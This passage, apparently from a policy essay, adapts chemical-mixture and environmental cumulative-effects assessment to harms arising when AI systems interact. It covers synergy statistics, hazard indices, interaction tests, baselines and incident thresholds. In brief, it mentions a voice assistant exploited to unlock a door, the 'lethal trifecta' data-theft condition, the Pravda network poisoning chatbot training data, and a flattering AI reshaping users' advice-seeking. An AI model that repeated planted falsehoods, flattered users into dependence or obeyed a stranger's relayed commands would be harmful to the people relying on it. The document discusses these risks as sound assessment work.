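Much of the gap between 3 and 77 per cent comes from differences in method. When Cedergreen and colleagues compared the same insect deaths with the plain sum of effects instead of independent action, the average excess of 13 points became a shortfall of about one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of combinations counted as synergistic also depends on the threshold. The 2023 figure of 77 per cent includes every combination whose mortality exceeded the prediction at all. When Cedergreen and colleagues ignored differences of up to five points, the figure fell to 66 per cent. They note that it would fall considerably further if they could account for the uncertainty in each experiment. No comparable figure exists for the twofold criterion, because the parasite studies rarely tested enough doses.

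Researchers also choose what to combine. About 86 per cent of the parasite experiments were on pests, and many of the researchers wanted a parasite and a little insecticide to kill more insects together. Four publications supplied 41 per cent of the data. When a study reported deaths at several times, Cedergreen and colleagues used the time with the largest deviation from the prediction, which also tends to raise the rate.

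Weak stressors produce synergy more easily than strong ones because their predicted joint effect leaves more room below 100 per cent. Under independent action, two stressors that each kill 10 per cent of a population should together kill 19 per cent, so the result can exceed the prediction by up to 81 percentage points. If each kills 80 per cent, the prediction is 96 per cent, and the result can exceed it by at most four points.

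The joint effect of the same two stressors can be additive, antagonistic or synergistic, depending on what is measured and when. King, van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), in *Interactions among multiple stressors vary with exposure duration and biological response*, exposed a single-celled marine alga to the weedkiller diuron and to shade for three days. After one day the effects on photosynthesis were mostly antagonistic, and many of these antagonisms then weakened. In the same flasks, the effects on growth became synergistic as diuron concentration and exposure time increased. The right classification therefore depends on which response is of interest and after how long.

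We therefore can't use any of these percentages to estimate how often two AI systems will interact. The pattern among the pesticides may be more useful. Of the 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures Cedergreen gathered, 69 contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the nerve enzyme cholinesterase. Both groups interfere with an animal's ability to break down other poisons. Synergy was rare overall but common around chemicals that disable a defence, which suggests that an assessor should look for AI systems that disable defences too.

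### The regulators' shortcuts

Regulators cannot run an experiment for every mixture, so they use rules that need only data on single chemicals. The commonest is the hazard index. If dᵢ is a person's daily dose of chemical i and Rᵢ is the daily dose that the regulator considers safe, then

hazard index = d₁/R₁ + d₂/R₂ + … + dₙ/Rₙ

This is concentration addition with safe doses in place of harmful ones. Someone who takes in ten pesticides at 30 per cent of their safe doses has an index of 3, though each pesticide is below its own safe dose. An index above 1 is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't mean anyone will fall ill, because regulators set safe doses well below the level that causes harm.

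The index is calculated on the assumption that there is no synergy, so it cannot detect any. For pesticides this error is usually tolerable, because 88 per cent of the pairs in Cedergreen's review were within a factor of two of concentration addition predictions. She concluded that regulators should give priority to adding up the chemicals that people and wildlife encounter together, and address true synergy afterwards.

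An index of every chemical would add together substances that damage different organs, so regulators must decide which ones belong in the same sum. US regulators group pesticides by common mechanism, as the 1996 law requires. The best-known group is the organophosphates, insecticides that block cholinesterase. The EPA expresses each one as an equivalent amount of a reference chemical and adds the amounts. Domingo and Nadal (2026), in *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, call the law a notable advance, but the work is slow. The EPA did not complete its cumulative assessment of the organophosphates until 2006, ten years after the law passed.

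Grouping chemicals by mechanism also misses some joint effects. The experiments on male sex hormones showed that the effects of chemicals with different mechanisms can add up if they damage the same organ, and Fox and colleagues report that European food regulators have accepted this as a cautious default for pesticides. Synergy is a bigger problem because it often occurs between chemicals in different groups. In Cedergreen's data, triazine weedkillers appeared in synergistic pairs only with organophosphates. A regulator who assessed triazines and organophosphates as separate groups would miss all of those pairs.

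The European Union has considered a cruder rule, the mixture assessment factor, which does not require grouping substances. Regulators would divide the safe level of each substance by a fixed number to leave room for the others. With a factor of five, five substances at their new limits would add up to one full safe dose. The rule is easy to apply, but it is too weak when people are exposed to fifty substances at their limits and needlessly strict for a substance that adds almost nothing to the total.

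The EU has never adopted the mixture assessment factor, so it has no record to judge. The European Commission put it forward under its 2020 chemicals strategy as a possible change to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor* (Rudén, 2025) pressed for it on behalf of 250 scientists. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the Commission's first draft of a revised law in September 2025, and Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that there would be no proposal. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes her as saying that reopening the law would not help at a time when "we need certainty and predictability".

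The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes without a vote of the whole Parliament. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, considers the factor worth watching for that reason, but confirms that EU law did not require it as of September 2026. She also points to a newer version, the mixture *allocation* factor, which scientists proposed in the journal *Science*. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) traces this version to the EPA's idea of a "risk cup", in which all the chemicals share one limit on acceptable risk and regulators restrict most tightly the ones that use up most of it. This is fairer than a fixed factor, but regulators would have to know which other chemicals contribute to the risk.

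### A two-by-two test for AI systems

AI assessors have an advantage over the people who study rivers, because they can often run the same scenario many times with and without each system. The basic experiment has four conditions: neither system, only A, only B, and both. If Y₀, Y_A, Y_B and Y_AB are the average amounts of harm in these conditions, the interaction term is

I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y₀

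The interaction term is the harm that B adds when A is present, minus the harm that B adds when A is absent. In a hypothetical clinic, patients miss 20 of every 1,000 appointments when receptionists handle both scheduling and email, 30 when an AI system handles only scheduling, 40 when one handles only email, and 90 when AI systems handle both. Separately, the scheduler adds 10 missed appointments and the email system adds 20, so without an interaction patients would miss 50 with both. The interaction term is (90 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 40 extra missed appointments. Perhaps the scheduler moves appointments while the email system is still confirming the old times.

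This term uses the plain sum as its no-interaction prediction, so it inherits the ambiguity of the delivery example. With 40 per cent failures from each component and 70 per cent from both, it comes to 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.1, which is antagonism. King and colleagues used a version based on independent action. If S is the fraction that survives in each condition, their term is

ln[(S_AB × S₀) / (S_A × S_B)]

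For the deliveries this is ln[(0.3 × 1) / (0.6 × 0.6)], or about −0.18. A negative value means fewer survivors than predicted, which is synergy. An assessor should choose between the two before seeing the results, or a developer could pick the more favorable one afterwards.

Interactions are also harder to measure than separate effects, because the random error in all four conditions enters the calculation. A language model may respond differently each time it runs, so an assessor learns very little from one run per condition. If harm occurs in about 10 per cent of runs and the assessor does 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the interaction term is √(4 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 6 percentage points. An interaction of less than about 12 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Doing 10,000 runs per condition reduces the standard error to 0.6 points, but that many runs are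 feasible only in a simulation, not in a clinic.

The test must also last long enough for an interaction to appear. In the German fuel markets, a natural two-by-two comparison, margins took about a year to start rising, so a week-long trial would have shown no interaction.

### Too many combinations

Twenty systems make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations of any size. Pairs can share controls, so testing every pair takes only 211 conditions: one with no system, 20 with one system and 190 with two. At 100 runs per condition, that is 21,100 runs. But a thousand systems make 499,500 pairs, and many AI systems change every few months, so tests may need to be repeated.

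One way to reduce the number of pairs is to test only systems that share something through which they could affect each other, such as a market, a data store, a group of staff or the air in a hallway. If the twenty systems fall into four groups of five with nothing in common between groups, only 40 pairs remain. This resembles grouping pesticides by mechanism and has the same weakness. A system that disables a safeguard may affect others it seems to share nothing with, as the azole fungicides do. Suppose that two of the twenty, in different groups, control passwords and security alerts for everyone. Testing these two against all the others as well brings the total to 69 pairs, still far fewer than 190.

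Software testers use a different method, which puts many components into each test. Eight tests are enough to try all 190 pairs in all four conditions. Every system is off in the first test. Each system is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each system. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for twenty systems. Any two systems are on together at least once, because two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Because their sets differ, each system is also on at least once while the other is off.

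Such a design works best when a harmful pair has an obvious effect, such as unlocking a door. A failed test shows only that something went wrong while about half of the systems were running, so the assessor then has to find the pair responsible. The design is much less suited to detecting small changes in a rate, and a third system could hide the problem by chance. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular three systems will run together. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because every pair of conditions in Willison's "lethal trifecta" would pass the tests, and only all three together let a stranger steal data.

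The chemical evidence gives some reason to worry about larger groups too. Cedergreen found synergy in 61 per cent of 33 antifouling mixtures with more than two chemicals, compared with 26 per cent of the pairs. Among pesticides, only one of 13 larger mixtures showed synergy. These samples are small and come from few studies, but they do not support the assumption that checking pairs will find most harmful interactions.

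Assessors can examine some combinations on paper. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors using this method trace chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The AI version includes a step called aspect interaction analysis. An "aspect" may be one of the AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools or connections, or a part of society it could affect. Assessors consider whether each pair of aspects would together create a new route to harm, make a known risk worse, or change its nature.

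In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system might together allow a sophisticated attack that no two of these aspects would. They recommend that assessors keep a catalogue of threats people have already seen or imagined, rather than work through every group of three aspects.

In this analysis, Wisakanto and colleagues pair aspects of a single AI system. They list harms from interactions between systems among the things to assess, but the pairing step doesn't match one company's product with another's. An assessor could extend it by pairing an aspect of one product with an aspect of another, for example the assistant's ability to read a stranger's message aloud and the lock's response to any voice in the hall. Going through 190 pairs of products this way might take a few weeks and would need no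 access to the systems. Assessors would find only the harms they thought of. The method would also be poor at detecting moderate synergy, because its bands for likelihood and severity may each cover a factor of ten, and the chemical synergies in Cedergreen's review were rarely larger than that.

Other proposals are less specific. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to evaluate how a model's capabilities interact and how models interact with each other. They warn that safety frameworks neglect the harm that current models could do when combined with smaller, specialised AI tools.

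### Is addition a safe default for AI?

If nobody has tested a combination, the assessor has to make an assumption about its effects. For chemicals, the usual assumption is that doses add up, and this can also work for AI systems that draw on a shared resource. Suppose a hospital's nurses can answer 50 alerts an hour, and two AI monitoring systems each send 30. Neither system causes delays alone, so adding up their separate delays would predict none. But their combined load is 30/50 + 30/50 = 1.2 times what the nurses can handle, so alerts will pile up, as the robotaxis' requests did in San Francisco. This sum is the hazard index used for chemicals, applied to alerts instead of doses. With it, the assessor can predict the problem without running an experiment or assuming that the two systems interact.

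The lock and the AI assistant have no such common unit. Neither alone would open the door in response to a stranger's text message, so the sum of their separate effects is zero, and independent action also gives zero. Concentration addition doesn't help, because no number of assistants or locks alone would open the door. Using additivity as the default here means assuming that the combination is safe.

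The chemical and ecological evidence for the default includes little about such cases, because researchers seldom combine two things that seem harmless. Of the 170 marine experiments that Piggott and colleagues reclassified, only one resembles the lock and the assistant, in that neither stressor had a detectable effect alone. The stressors were a toxin and ultraviolet light, and together they did harm. One experiment is far too few to estimate a rate.

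Replacing system B with a second copy of system A can help an assessor tell the two situations apart. Two copies of the same hospital monitor would overload the nurses just as two different monitors do, so adding their loads is appropriate. If two copies of A do no harm and neither do two copies of B, but A and B together do, then each system contributes something different and no sum of their separate effects will predict the result.

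When the separate effects are not zero but have no common unit, independent action is the natural choice, since it needs only the chance of harm from each system. However, it assumes that the systems' failures are unrelated, and AI systems often make the same mistakes. If two systems each spoil 40 per cent of deliveries, together they will spoil 64 per cent if their failures are unrelated, 40 per cent if they fail on exactly the same deliveries, and 80 per cent if they never fail on the same one. None of these cases involves interaction. An assessor who assumes independence and finds that 55 per cent fail will report antagonism. But if the two systems normally fail on the same deliveries, the correct prediction was 40 per cent, and running them together has made things considerably worse.

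Assessors can avoid this problem by comparing individual cases instead of percentages. They send the same 1,000 simulated deliveries through A alone, B alone and both together, repeating each enough times to allow for chance, and list the deliveries that fail only when both are running. This method doesn't require a common unit or any assumption about independence, and it works equally well when the separate effects are zero. Toxicologists can't use it, because an animal killed by chemical A can't then be tested with chemical B.

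## What is protected, the baseline and the limit

Anyone who runs such tests has already decided which systems to compare and what counts as harm. An assessor who starts from a product tends to look for the harms its maker had in mind. In the environmental method, the assessor instead chooses something worth protecting, then looks for everything that acts on it. This requires a baseline and a limit, but assessors often choose a poor baseline and set no limit.

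### Starting from what could be harmed

Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, contrasts the two directions of assessment. A company that wants a permit studies the stresses its project would cause, and reduces them until regulators and the public accept the project. A regional study measures how one receptor, such as the water quality of a lake, responds to all the human activity around it.

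The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Noble describes a 1,940-square-kilometre area of prairie and sand dunes in Saskatchewan with some 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five of the proposals for those wells went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects. An assessment that used the prairie before development as its baseline would have had to count every well and all the roads and trails, which average about 1.5 kilometres per square kilometre of land.

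In the same province, officials let a highway agency widen 110 kilometres of road without an assessment because they expected the builders to follow guidelines on protecting wetlands. A researcher later began an analysis with the wetlands and found more than 120 of them wholly or partly inside the construction zone, and 458 within 500 metres of the road.

Starting from the receptor is even more useful for combination harms. An assessor who starts from the security of the front door has to ask what could open the lock, including any device in the hall that produces speech, such as a television, a radio, or an AI assistant that reads text messages aloud. Starting from the assistant would give the assessor no reason to think about doors. The Canadian procedure would drop the assistant, but this approach keeps it because the assessor is looking for routes to the door.

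The method only works if people agree on what they are protecting. Nelson (2025), in *Conceptualization*, calls this the "matter of concern", a broader term than "valued component", because laws on fishing, water and land use also protect things. She argues that the rules should settle what and who matters, where the matter of concern begins and ends, which conditions would be unacceptable, and how any of this can change later. Fine particles in the air have a clear definition, so everyone can measure them and list their sources. But if a law protects only "air quality", one assessor may measure soot and another ozone, and nobody can combine their results.

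### Mapping many pressures at once

Marine scientists have turned this viewpoint into a formula. They divide the sea into small squares and give each square the score

I = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢ × Eⱼ × μᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is the intensity of pressure i in that square, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eⱼ is 1 if ecosystem j is present and 0 if absent. The weight μᵢⱼ is how vulnerable ecosystem j is to pressure i, often on a scale from 0 to 4. *Fine-Scale Cartography of Human Impacts along French Mediterranean Coasts* applies the formula to ten pressures and eleven habitats in squares 20 metres across. In their review of marine protected areas, Murray and colleagues found that this kind of map is the most widely used spatial method for assessing cumulative effects.

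Suppose a square contains seagrass and mud, and the intensity of trawling there is 0.5 and that of fertiliser run-off is 0.8. Experts rate seagrass's vulnerability as 3 to trawling and 2.5 to run-off, and mud's as 2 to trawling and 1 to run-off. The seagrass contributes 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5 and the mud contributes 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the square scores 5.3.

Such a map shows planners where pressures pile up and which contribute most. Run-off accounts for 2.8 of the 5.3 points here, so halving it would lower the score to 3.9. Researchers can also repeat the calculation to find trends, as in *Recent pace of change in human impact on the world's ocean*, which covers 14 pressures from 2003 to 2013.

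The map does not show whether the seagrass will survive. Its scores have no units and leave out synergy and antagonism, as *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves* explains for a similar model. The weights usually come from expert judgement, which "greatly increases uncertainty", according to *Cumulative Human Impacts on Mediterranean and Black Sea Marine Ecosystems*.

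Even the ranking of squares depends on whether researchers add or average the scores of the ecosystems in each square, a choice that has little to do with the sea. Early global maps added the scores, but *Spatial and temporal changes in cumulative human impacts on the world's ocean* averages them. A neighbour of the square above that has the same pressures but contains only seagrass scores 3.5 either way. The mixed square scores 5.3 by addition, which makes it look worse than its neighbour, but 2.65 by averaging, which makes it look better.

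An AI assessor could draw a similar map with towns or markets in place of squares of sea. The pressures might be the share of households with an energy agent or of shops with pricing software. This map could show where to look first. But the lock and the assistant would score zero, since each has a weight of zero by itself. The assessor could add a term for the pair, but only after thinking of that combination.

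Murray and colleagues found that only 6 of 35 projects included any method for making a decision. Without a limit, a map can show which places are under more pressure than others but not which are under too much.

### How baselines slip

Suppose a river has 100,000 salmon and the regulator approves any project that removes no more than 10 per cent of them. Twenty companies apply, one after another, and each project removes 5 per cent of the fish then in the river. If every assessor takes the current population as the baseline, all twenty projects pass, and about 36,000 salmon remain. If every assessor measures the total loss against the original 100,000, the third project fails, because it would bring that loss to 14 per cent.

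Ecologists call this a shifting baseline. It can happen even when every assessor is honest and measures the river correctly on the day. Murray and colleagues report that assessors often use the present as their baseline by default.

Current conditions can also look healthier than they are. Nelson points out that companies may hold permits they have not yet used, and that pumping from a well can take decades to lower groundwater some distance away. An assessor who measures only today's water level will miss harm that regulators have already allowed.

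An assessor needs a present-day baseline to find out what one mine will do to a river, because that means comparing the river with the mine to the river without it. But it is a mistake to use the same comparison to decide whether the river's condition is acceptable. Critics quoted by Nelson complain that assessments of industrial projects on Sámi reindeer pastures in northern Sweden never deliver anything better than what existed before the project. Under such assessments, pastures that were already in poor condition can at best stay that way.

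Developers sometimes argue that a project cannot do significant harm because the place is already badly damaged, which Nelson calls a "scorched earth" justification. California courts have taken the opposite view, that the worse the existing problem, the smaller the addition that should count as significant.

Some laws avoid the problem by fixing a date. The Paris Agreement measures warming from pre-industrial levels, and South Australia aims to restore wilderness to its condition before European colonisation. But climate change may make it impossible to restore conditions from a distant date. Other laws set a limit that needs no baseline. Bhutan's constitution requires forest to cover at least 60 per cent of the country.

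### Limits and small shares

Nelson calls limits "cumulative threshold conditions", and they apply whatever causes the change. She distinguishes them from ecological thresholds, the points at which ecosystems suddenly change. Scientists can predict how cloudy a lake will become if farmers use more fertiliser, but how cloudy is too cloudy depends on what people want from the lake.

Without a limit, each contribution is easy to dismiss as small. If 200 projects each use 0.5 per cent of a limit, together they use all of it, even though each company can truthfully say that its share is tiny.

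A Canadian case involved almost exactly this share. *The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act and Global Climate Change* (Kruger, 2009) describes Imperial Oil's Kearl oil sands project, which the company expected to emit 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 0.51 per cent of Canada's emissions. A review panel found that the project was unlikely to cause significant harm. Environmental groups went to court, and in 2008 a federal judge ruled that the panel had not explained how so large an amount could be insignificant.

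The panel then gave its reasons, saying that there was very little evidence that the emissions would cause significant harm and that Imperial Oil would follow Alberta's targets for emissions intensity. Such targets limit emissions relative to economic output, so total emissions can still rise if output grows. The government approved the project three months after the ruling. About 200 projects of that size would double Canada's emissions, and the panel's reasoning would apply equally to each of them.

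Kruger recognises that the opposite rule is also unattractive, because if every contribution to a huge problem is significant, even a single new bus would count as significant. He suggests that regulators set emissions benchmarks, compare each project with its alternatives, and let a company that exceeds a benchmark proceed if it makes verifiable reductions.

A project's share of the remaining room is a more useful figure than its share of the limit. If earlier projects have used 20 per cent of the limit, a project that needs 0.5 per cent takes less than a hundredth of what is left. If they have used 99.5 per cent, the same project takes all of it. This calculation has to include permits that companies have not yet used. Noble reports that governments have allocated more than 100 per cent of the water in at least one of western Canada's major river systems. How to divide the remaining room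 among applicants is a separate question of fairness.

The defender of a small project has a better argument when harm rises steadily, without a sharp threshold. Each tonne of carbon then does roughly the same small amount of damage, and a project may be justified if its benefits outweigh the damage it does. This argument requires an estimate of that damage, and the project's share of the total is irrelevant to it.

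### How often assessors set a limit

Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, examined ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Assessors used a numerical threshold for fewer than 10 per cent of the valued components and mostly relied on reasoned argument for the rest. They very rarely found a significant impact, and whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, they found a reason to call it insignificant. Sometimes they said the effect was brief or covered a small area, or that the model was uncertain. In other cases they switched to a weaker threshold or made the scorched earth argument, that conditions had already exceeded the threshold before the project began.

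Hegmann published a critique of the study under the same title. In *Response to Critique* (2019), Singh, Lerner and the study's seven other researchers summarise the objections, including that they had defamed practitioners and wanted to turn impact assessment into a scientific enterprise. Ten assessments from one province cannot establish a worldwide rate, and some of the excuses may have been sound. But if assessors dismiss every exceedance, the thresholds have no effect on the outcome.

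Lack of data is part of the explanation. *A Pragmatic Approach for Developing Landbase Cumulative Effects Assessments with Aggregated Impacts* calls setting thresholds a major scientific challenge, because research is scarce and the factors may depend on one another in unknown ways. Yet limits are common outside impact assessment. India, for example, has national limits on the concentration of air pollutants. Nelson suggests linking impact assessment more closely to such laws, so that nobody sets the limit with a particular project in mind.

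### What AI assessors could protect

Grid stability is probably the easiest valued component to define. Engineers continuously measure the frequency of the alternating current, which falls when demand exceeds supply. British rules normally require it to stay within 1 per cent of 50 hertz. This limit needs no baseline year and applies whatever the cause, whether a power station fails or a million AI agents start charging cars in the same minute.

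Margins, used in the study of German fuel stations, are a good measure of price competition, but there is no agreed limit. An authority that watched margins in every local market could have noticed the rise without knowing which stations used pricing software. It would still have had to find the cause, because margins also rise when a competitor closes. Competition law mostly concerns what firms do, such as agreeing to fix prices, so the authority would also have had to decide for itself how large a rise was too large.

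A driver who pays two cents a litre too much is unlikely to sue. Smuha calls this the "threshold problem": the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of challenging it. The total loss across a country may still be large, so the valued component has to be the market rather than the individual driver.

Reliable public information, like "air quality", is too broad to measure until someone chooses a part of it. One possible measure is how often chatbots repeat known falsehoods about the news. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. The company NewsGuard audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33 per cent of the time.

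Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the wider Russian operation. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete access to every developer's data would not have revealed it. This is good evidence for starting an assessment with what needs protection, since an assessor who examined only the chatbots' records would have missed the source of the problem.

### Users' independent judgement

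Of the things that might be protected, people's ability to think for themselves is the hardest to assess. Šucha has proposed the most detailed method, which describes a person's exposure to AI along five dimensions: how often they use AI systems, for how long, how strongly the systems shape their thinking, how many different systems they use, and at what stage of life they use them.

He then distinguishes three models of accumulation. Suppose researchers give an attention test to people who use one, three or five AI systems. Under additive accumulation, average scores might fall by 1, 3 and 5 points. Under synergistic accumulation, they might fall by 1, 5 and 12. Under threshold accumulation, they might not change for the first two groups but fall by 10 for the third.

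The framework has no formula for combining the five dimensions into a single figure, so it cannot be used to rank an hour a day with one companion app against ten minutes each with six tools. It also doesn't specify the critical level in the threshold model. It lists what to measure, but an assessor could not yet use it to approve or reject a product.

Šucha suggests five ways exposure could do harm: weaker attention, emotional dependency, poorer social connection, dependency in decision-making, and a less coherent sense of identity. For each one, he separates what studies have found from what he suspects, and names results that would count against his hypothesis.

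The evidence is strongest for decision-making. People who use satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory, people make less effort to remember facts they expect to look up, and automation reduces people's sense of control over an action. But these studies mostly concern older technologies and single skills. Šucha hypothesises that delegating many small decisions weakens judgement in general. He accepts that the hypothesis would be weaker if people who delegate heavily still decide well in areas they have kept for themselves.

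The evidence on attention is weaker. People who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but the average effect is small, and attempts to repeat experiments on whether a nearby phone reduces mental capacity have had mixed results. For identity, he relies partly on correlations between social media use and distress.

Newer chatbot studies reviewed by Li and colleagues report conflicting results on emotional dependency and social connection. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated conversations with a flattering AI changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. In a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, the type of chatbot use assigned to participants had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because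 unhappy people use chatbots more. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

Šucha would use existing psychological tests to find out whether effects accumulate across a population. These include a standard task for sustained attention, questionnaires on emotional control and sense of coherence, survey questions about social connection, and decision-making tasks. Governments could add them to the PISA school tests, the European Social Survey and national health surveys.

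In his plan, researchers spend the first three years testing whether exposure predicts differences between pilot populations after controlling for demographic factors. Trials of cumulative assessment with AI developers run from the second year to the fourth, and researchers add the tests that prove valid to the regular surveys between the third year and the fifth. If the first phase finds no association, he accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens.

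The plan is sensible, but it is too late to measure a baseline from before chatbots were widely used. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, and those who still avoid them probably differ from users in other ways. Older data partly solve this problem for social connection, because the European Social Survey has asked people since 2002 how often they meet friends, but researchers cannot go back and test the attention of schoolchildren in 2019.

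Šucha also acknowledges that people choose and shape their use of technology, unlike someone who breathes polluted air, and that most of the pathways still need causal evidence. He proposes simulating populations of artificial people to predict effects decades ahead, though he says such models need checking against real outcomes. Li and colleagues argue that simulated users can help researchers explore patterns of conversation, but that simulated distress or dependence does not show that real people would become distressed or dependent.

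### When is a change in users a harm?

Li and colleagues share Šucha's concern about slow effects. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because a catastrophe or a single dangerous answer is easier to notice. But they warn that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. People ask for advice because they want to change what they believe or do. An assistant may change someone's answers on a questionnaire by making them more confident or less lonely.

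This warning applies to every one of Šucha's indicators. If drivers remember fewer routes because their phones store them, a test of spatial memory will show a decline. Whether the decline matters depends on how often they need to find their way without a phone. Environmental assessors have the same difficulty. In Nelson's example, grazing in the Alps can be a cultural practice worth protecting or a threat to the forests that would grow back without it. The assessor has to say in advance which outcome would be bad and why.

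For that reason, Li and colleagues want researchers to record separately a system's behaviour, changes in how people use it, and the effects on their lives. Agreeing with everything a user says is an example of an assistant's behaviour. If the user then asks it for advice more often, that is a change in use. Only a further effect, such as the user becoming less satisfied with human relationships, might count as harm.

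An average can also hide harm. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest. If a third of users gain three points on a wellbeing scale, a third lose three and a third don't change, the average change is zero. A limit on the share of users who lose three points might be exceeded even though a limit on the average would not. However, researchers who test enough subgroups will find some apparent harm by chance.

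Measuring these effects can itself intrude on people's privacy, because it may require recording their private conversations over months. Li and colleagues recommend getting consent, collecting as little data as possible and keeping it only briefly.

### Limits counted per incident

Laws on AI incidents usually set their limits for one event at a time. To study whether this matters, Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases, including a cyberattack, a suspected poison plot and the mass spread of sexual deepfakes.

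California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that the law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. Sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents would not reach the threshold.

The detailed rules under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, require a firm to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. One of the thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. Suppose the same faulty software causes four outages at a bank, each affecting 30,000 different clients. No outage reaches the threshold alone, but together they affect 120,000 clients.

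The deepfake case shows why this could matter for AI. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might rate 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5.

They report that combining incidents pushed the deepfake case over the severity threshold of 4, but that it never scored above 3 in any single category of harm. It scored 3 in several categories, and their scale has no way to combine harms of different kinds, such as distress and loss of dignity. Chemical regulators have the safe dose as a common unit, but nobody has agreed on one for these harms. They also designed the criteria that the ten cases tested, and other assessors might have scored the cases differently.

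DORA's rule would help less with combination harms because it groups incidents by cause. Twelve farms that together drain a stream have no common fault, and neither do a door lock and a voice assistant from different companies. A regulator could instead group incidents by what they damage. If police recorded every burglary in which a voice command unlocked the door, they would notice a pattern even if each case involved a different pair of products.

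Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that have no separate incidents to count. Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors. A regulator would never act on such a condition if it waited for a distinct event, but treating the condition as a permanent emergency would make the alarm meaningless.

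One proposed method comes from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies could do the same for signs of distress among users if they agreed on definitions and measured continuously. At present, OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness while Anthropic looks for conversations that could undermine a user's autonomy, so nobody can combine their figures.

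This method can reintroduce the shifting baseline. Suppose a regulator acts only if the rate of distress rises by more than 10 per cent in a quarter. A rise of 5 per cent every quarter never triggers action, yet the rate more than doubles in under four years. A rate can also hide growth in use. If ChatGPT's users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, a million people would be affected and the regulator would not act. A regulator can prevent both problems by also comparing each quarter with a fixed starting date and limiting the total number of people affected.

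### Holding a baseline while AI changes

A fixed starting date is harder to defend when the technology changes every few months. Suppose the cost of running a model of a given ability falls by 90% each year. At that rate, it halves in less than four months, and a product that few households could afford one year may be in common use the next.

This changes only the pressure on a system, though. In the notation of the marine maps, D may change every month as cheaper models lead more people to deploy more agents, and μ may change as the agents become more capable. The baseline for a fuel market or a power grid does not have to change with them. An assessor can keep the 2016 margins as the baseline for German fuel prices no matter how many times stations replace their pricing software.

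The estimate of the pressure does need frequent revision. An annual review would be too slow for a product whose running cost has fallen to a tenth since the last review. It would be better to start a new review when something relevant changes, such as the number of deployments doubling. Šucha proposes something similar, in which developers record how their systems change and a review begins automatically when a measured effect approaches a limit.

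A baseline becomes less informative over time because things other than AI also change. Electric cars alter demand on the grid, and a war can alter fuel margins. Researchers can correct for this by comparing places that have adopted a technology with similar places that have not, as the German study did. But places without the technology become rarer as its price falls, and those that remain become less typical. A regulator that wants this comparison has to arrange it early, for example by asking a company to introduce a product in some towns a year before others.

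Sometimes the baseline or limit will be wrong and need to be changed. Nelson recommends a public procedure for this, but warns against making changes too easy, since frequent revisions can disguise a decline. Australia deliberately made it difficult to remove areas from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park by requiring a resolution of both houses of parliament.

Nebraska can act before the data are complete. If a state agency suspects that users have already claimed all the water in a connected river and aquifer, it can make a preliminary finding, and default restrictions apply while it investigates. Even if the agency later reverses the finding, special rules stay in place for at least four years. An AI regulator could likewise set a provisional limit on, for example, how much household electricity demand may respond to the same signal, and relax it if tests showed that the grid could handle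 a larger response. Four years is a long time in AI, so the provisional period would have to be much shorter.

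## Foreseeability: which other technologies an assessment must count

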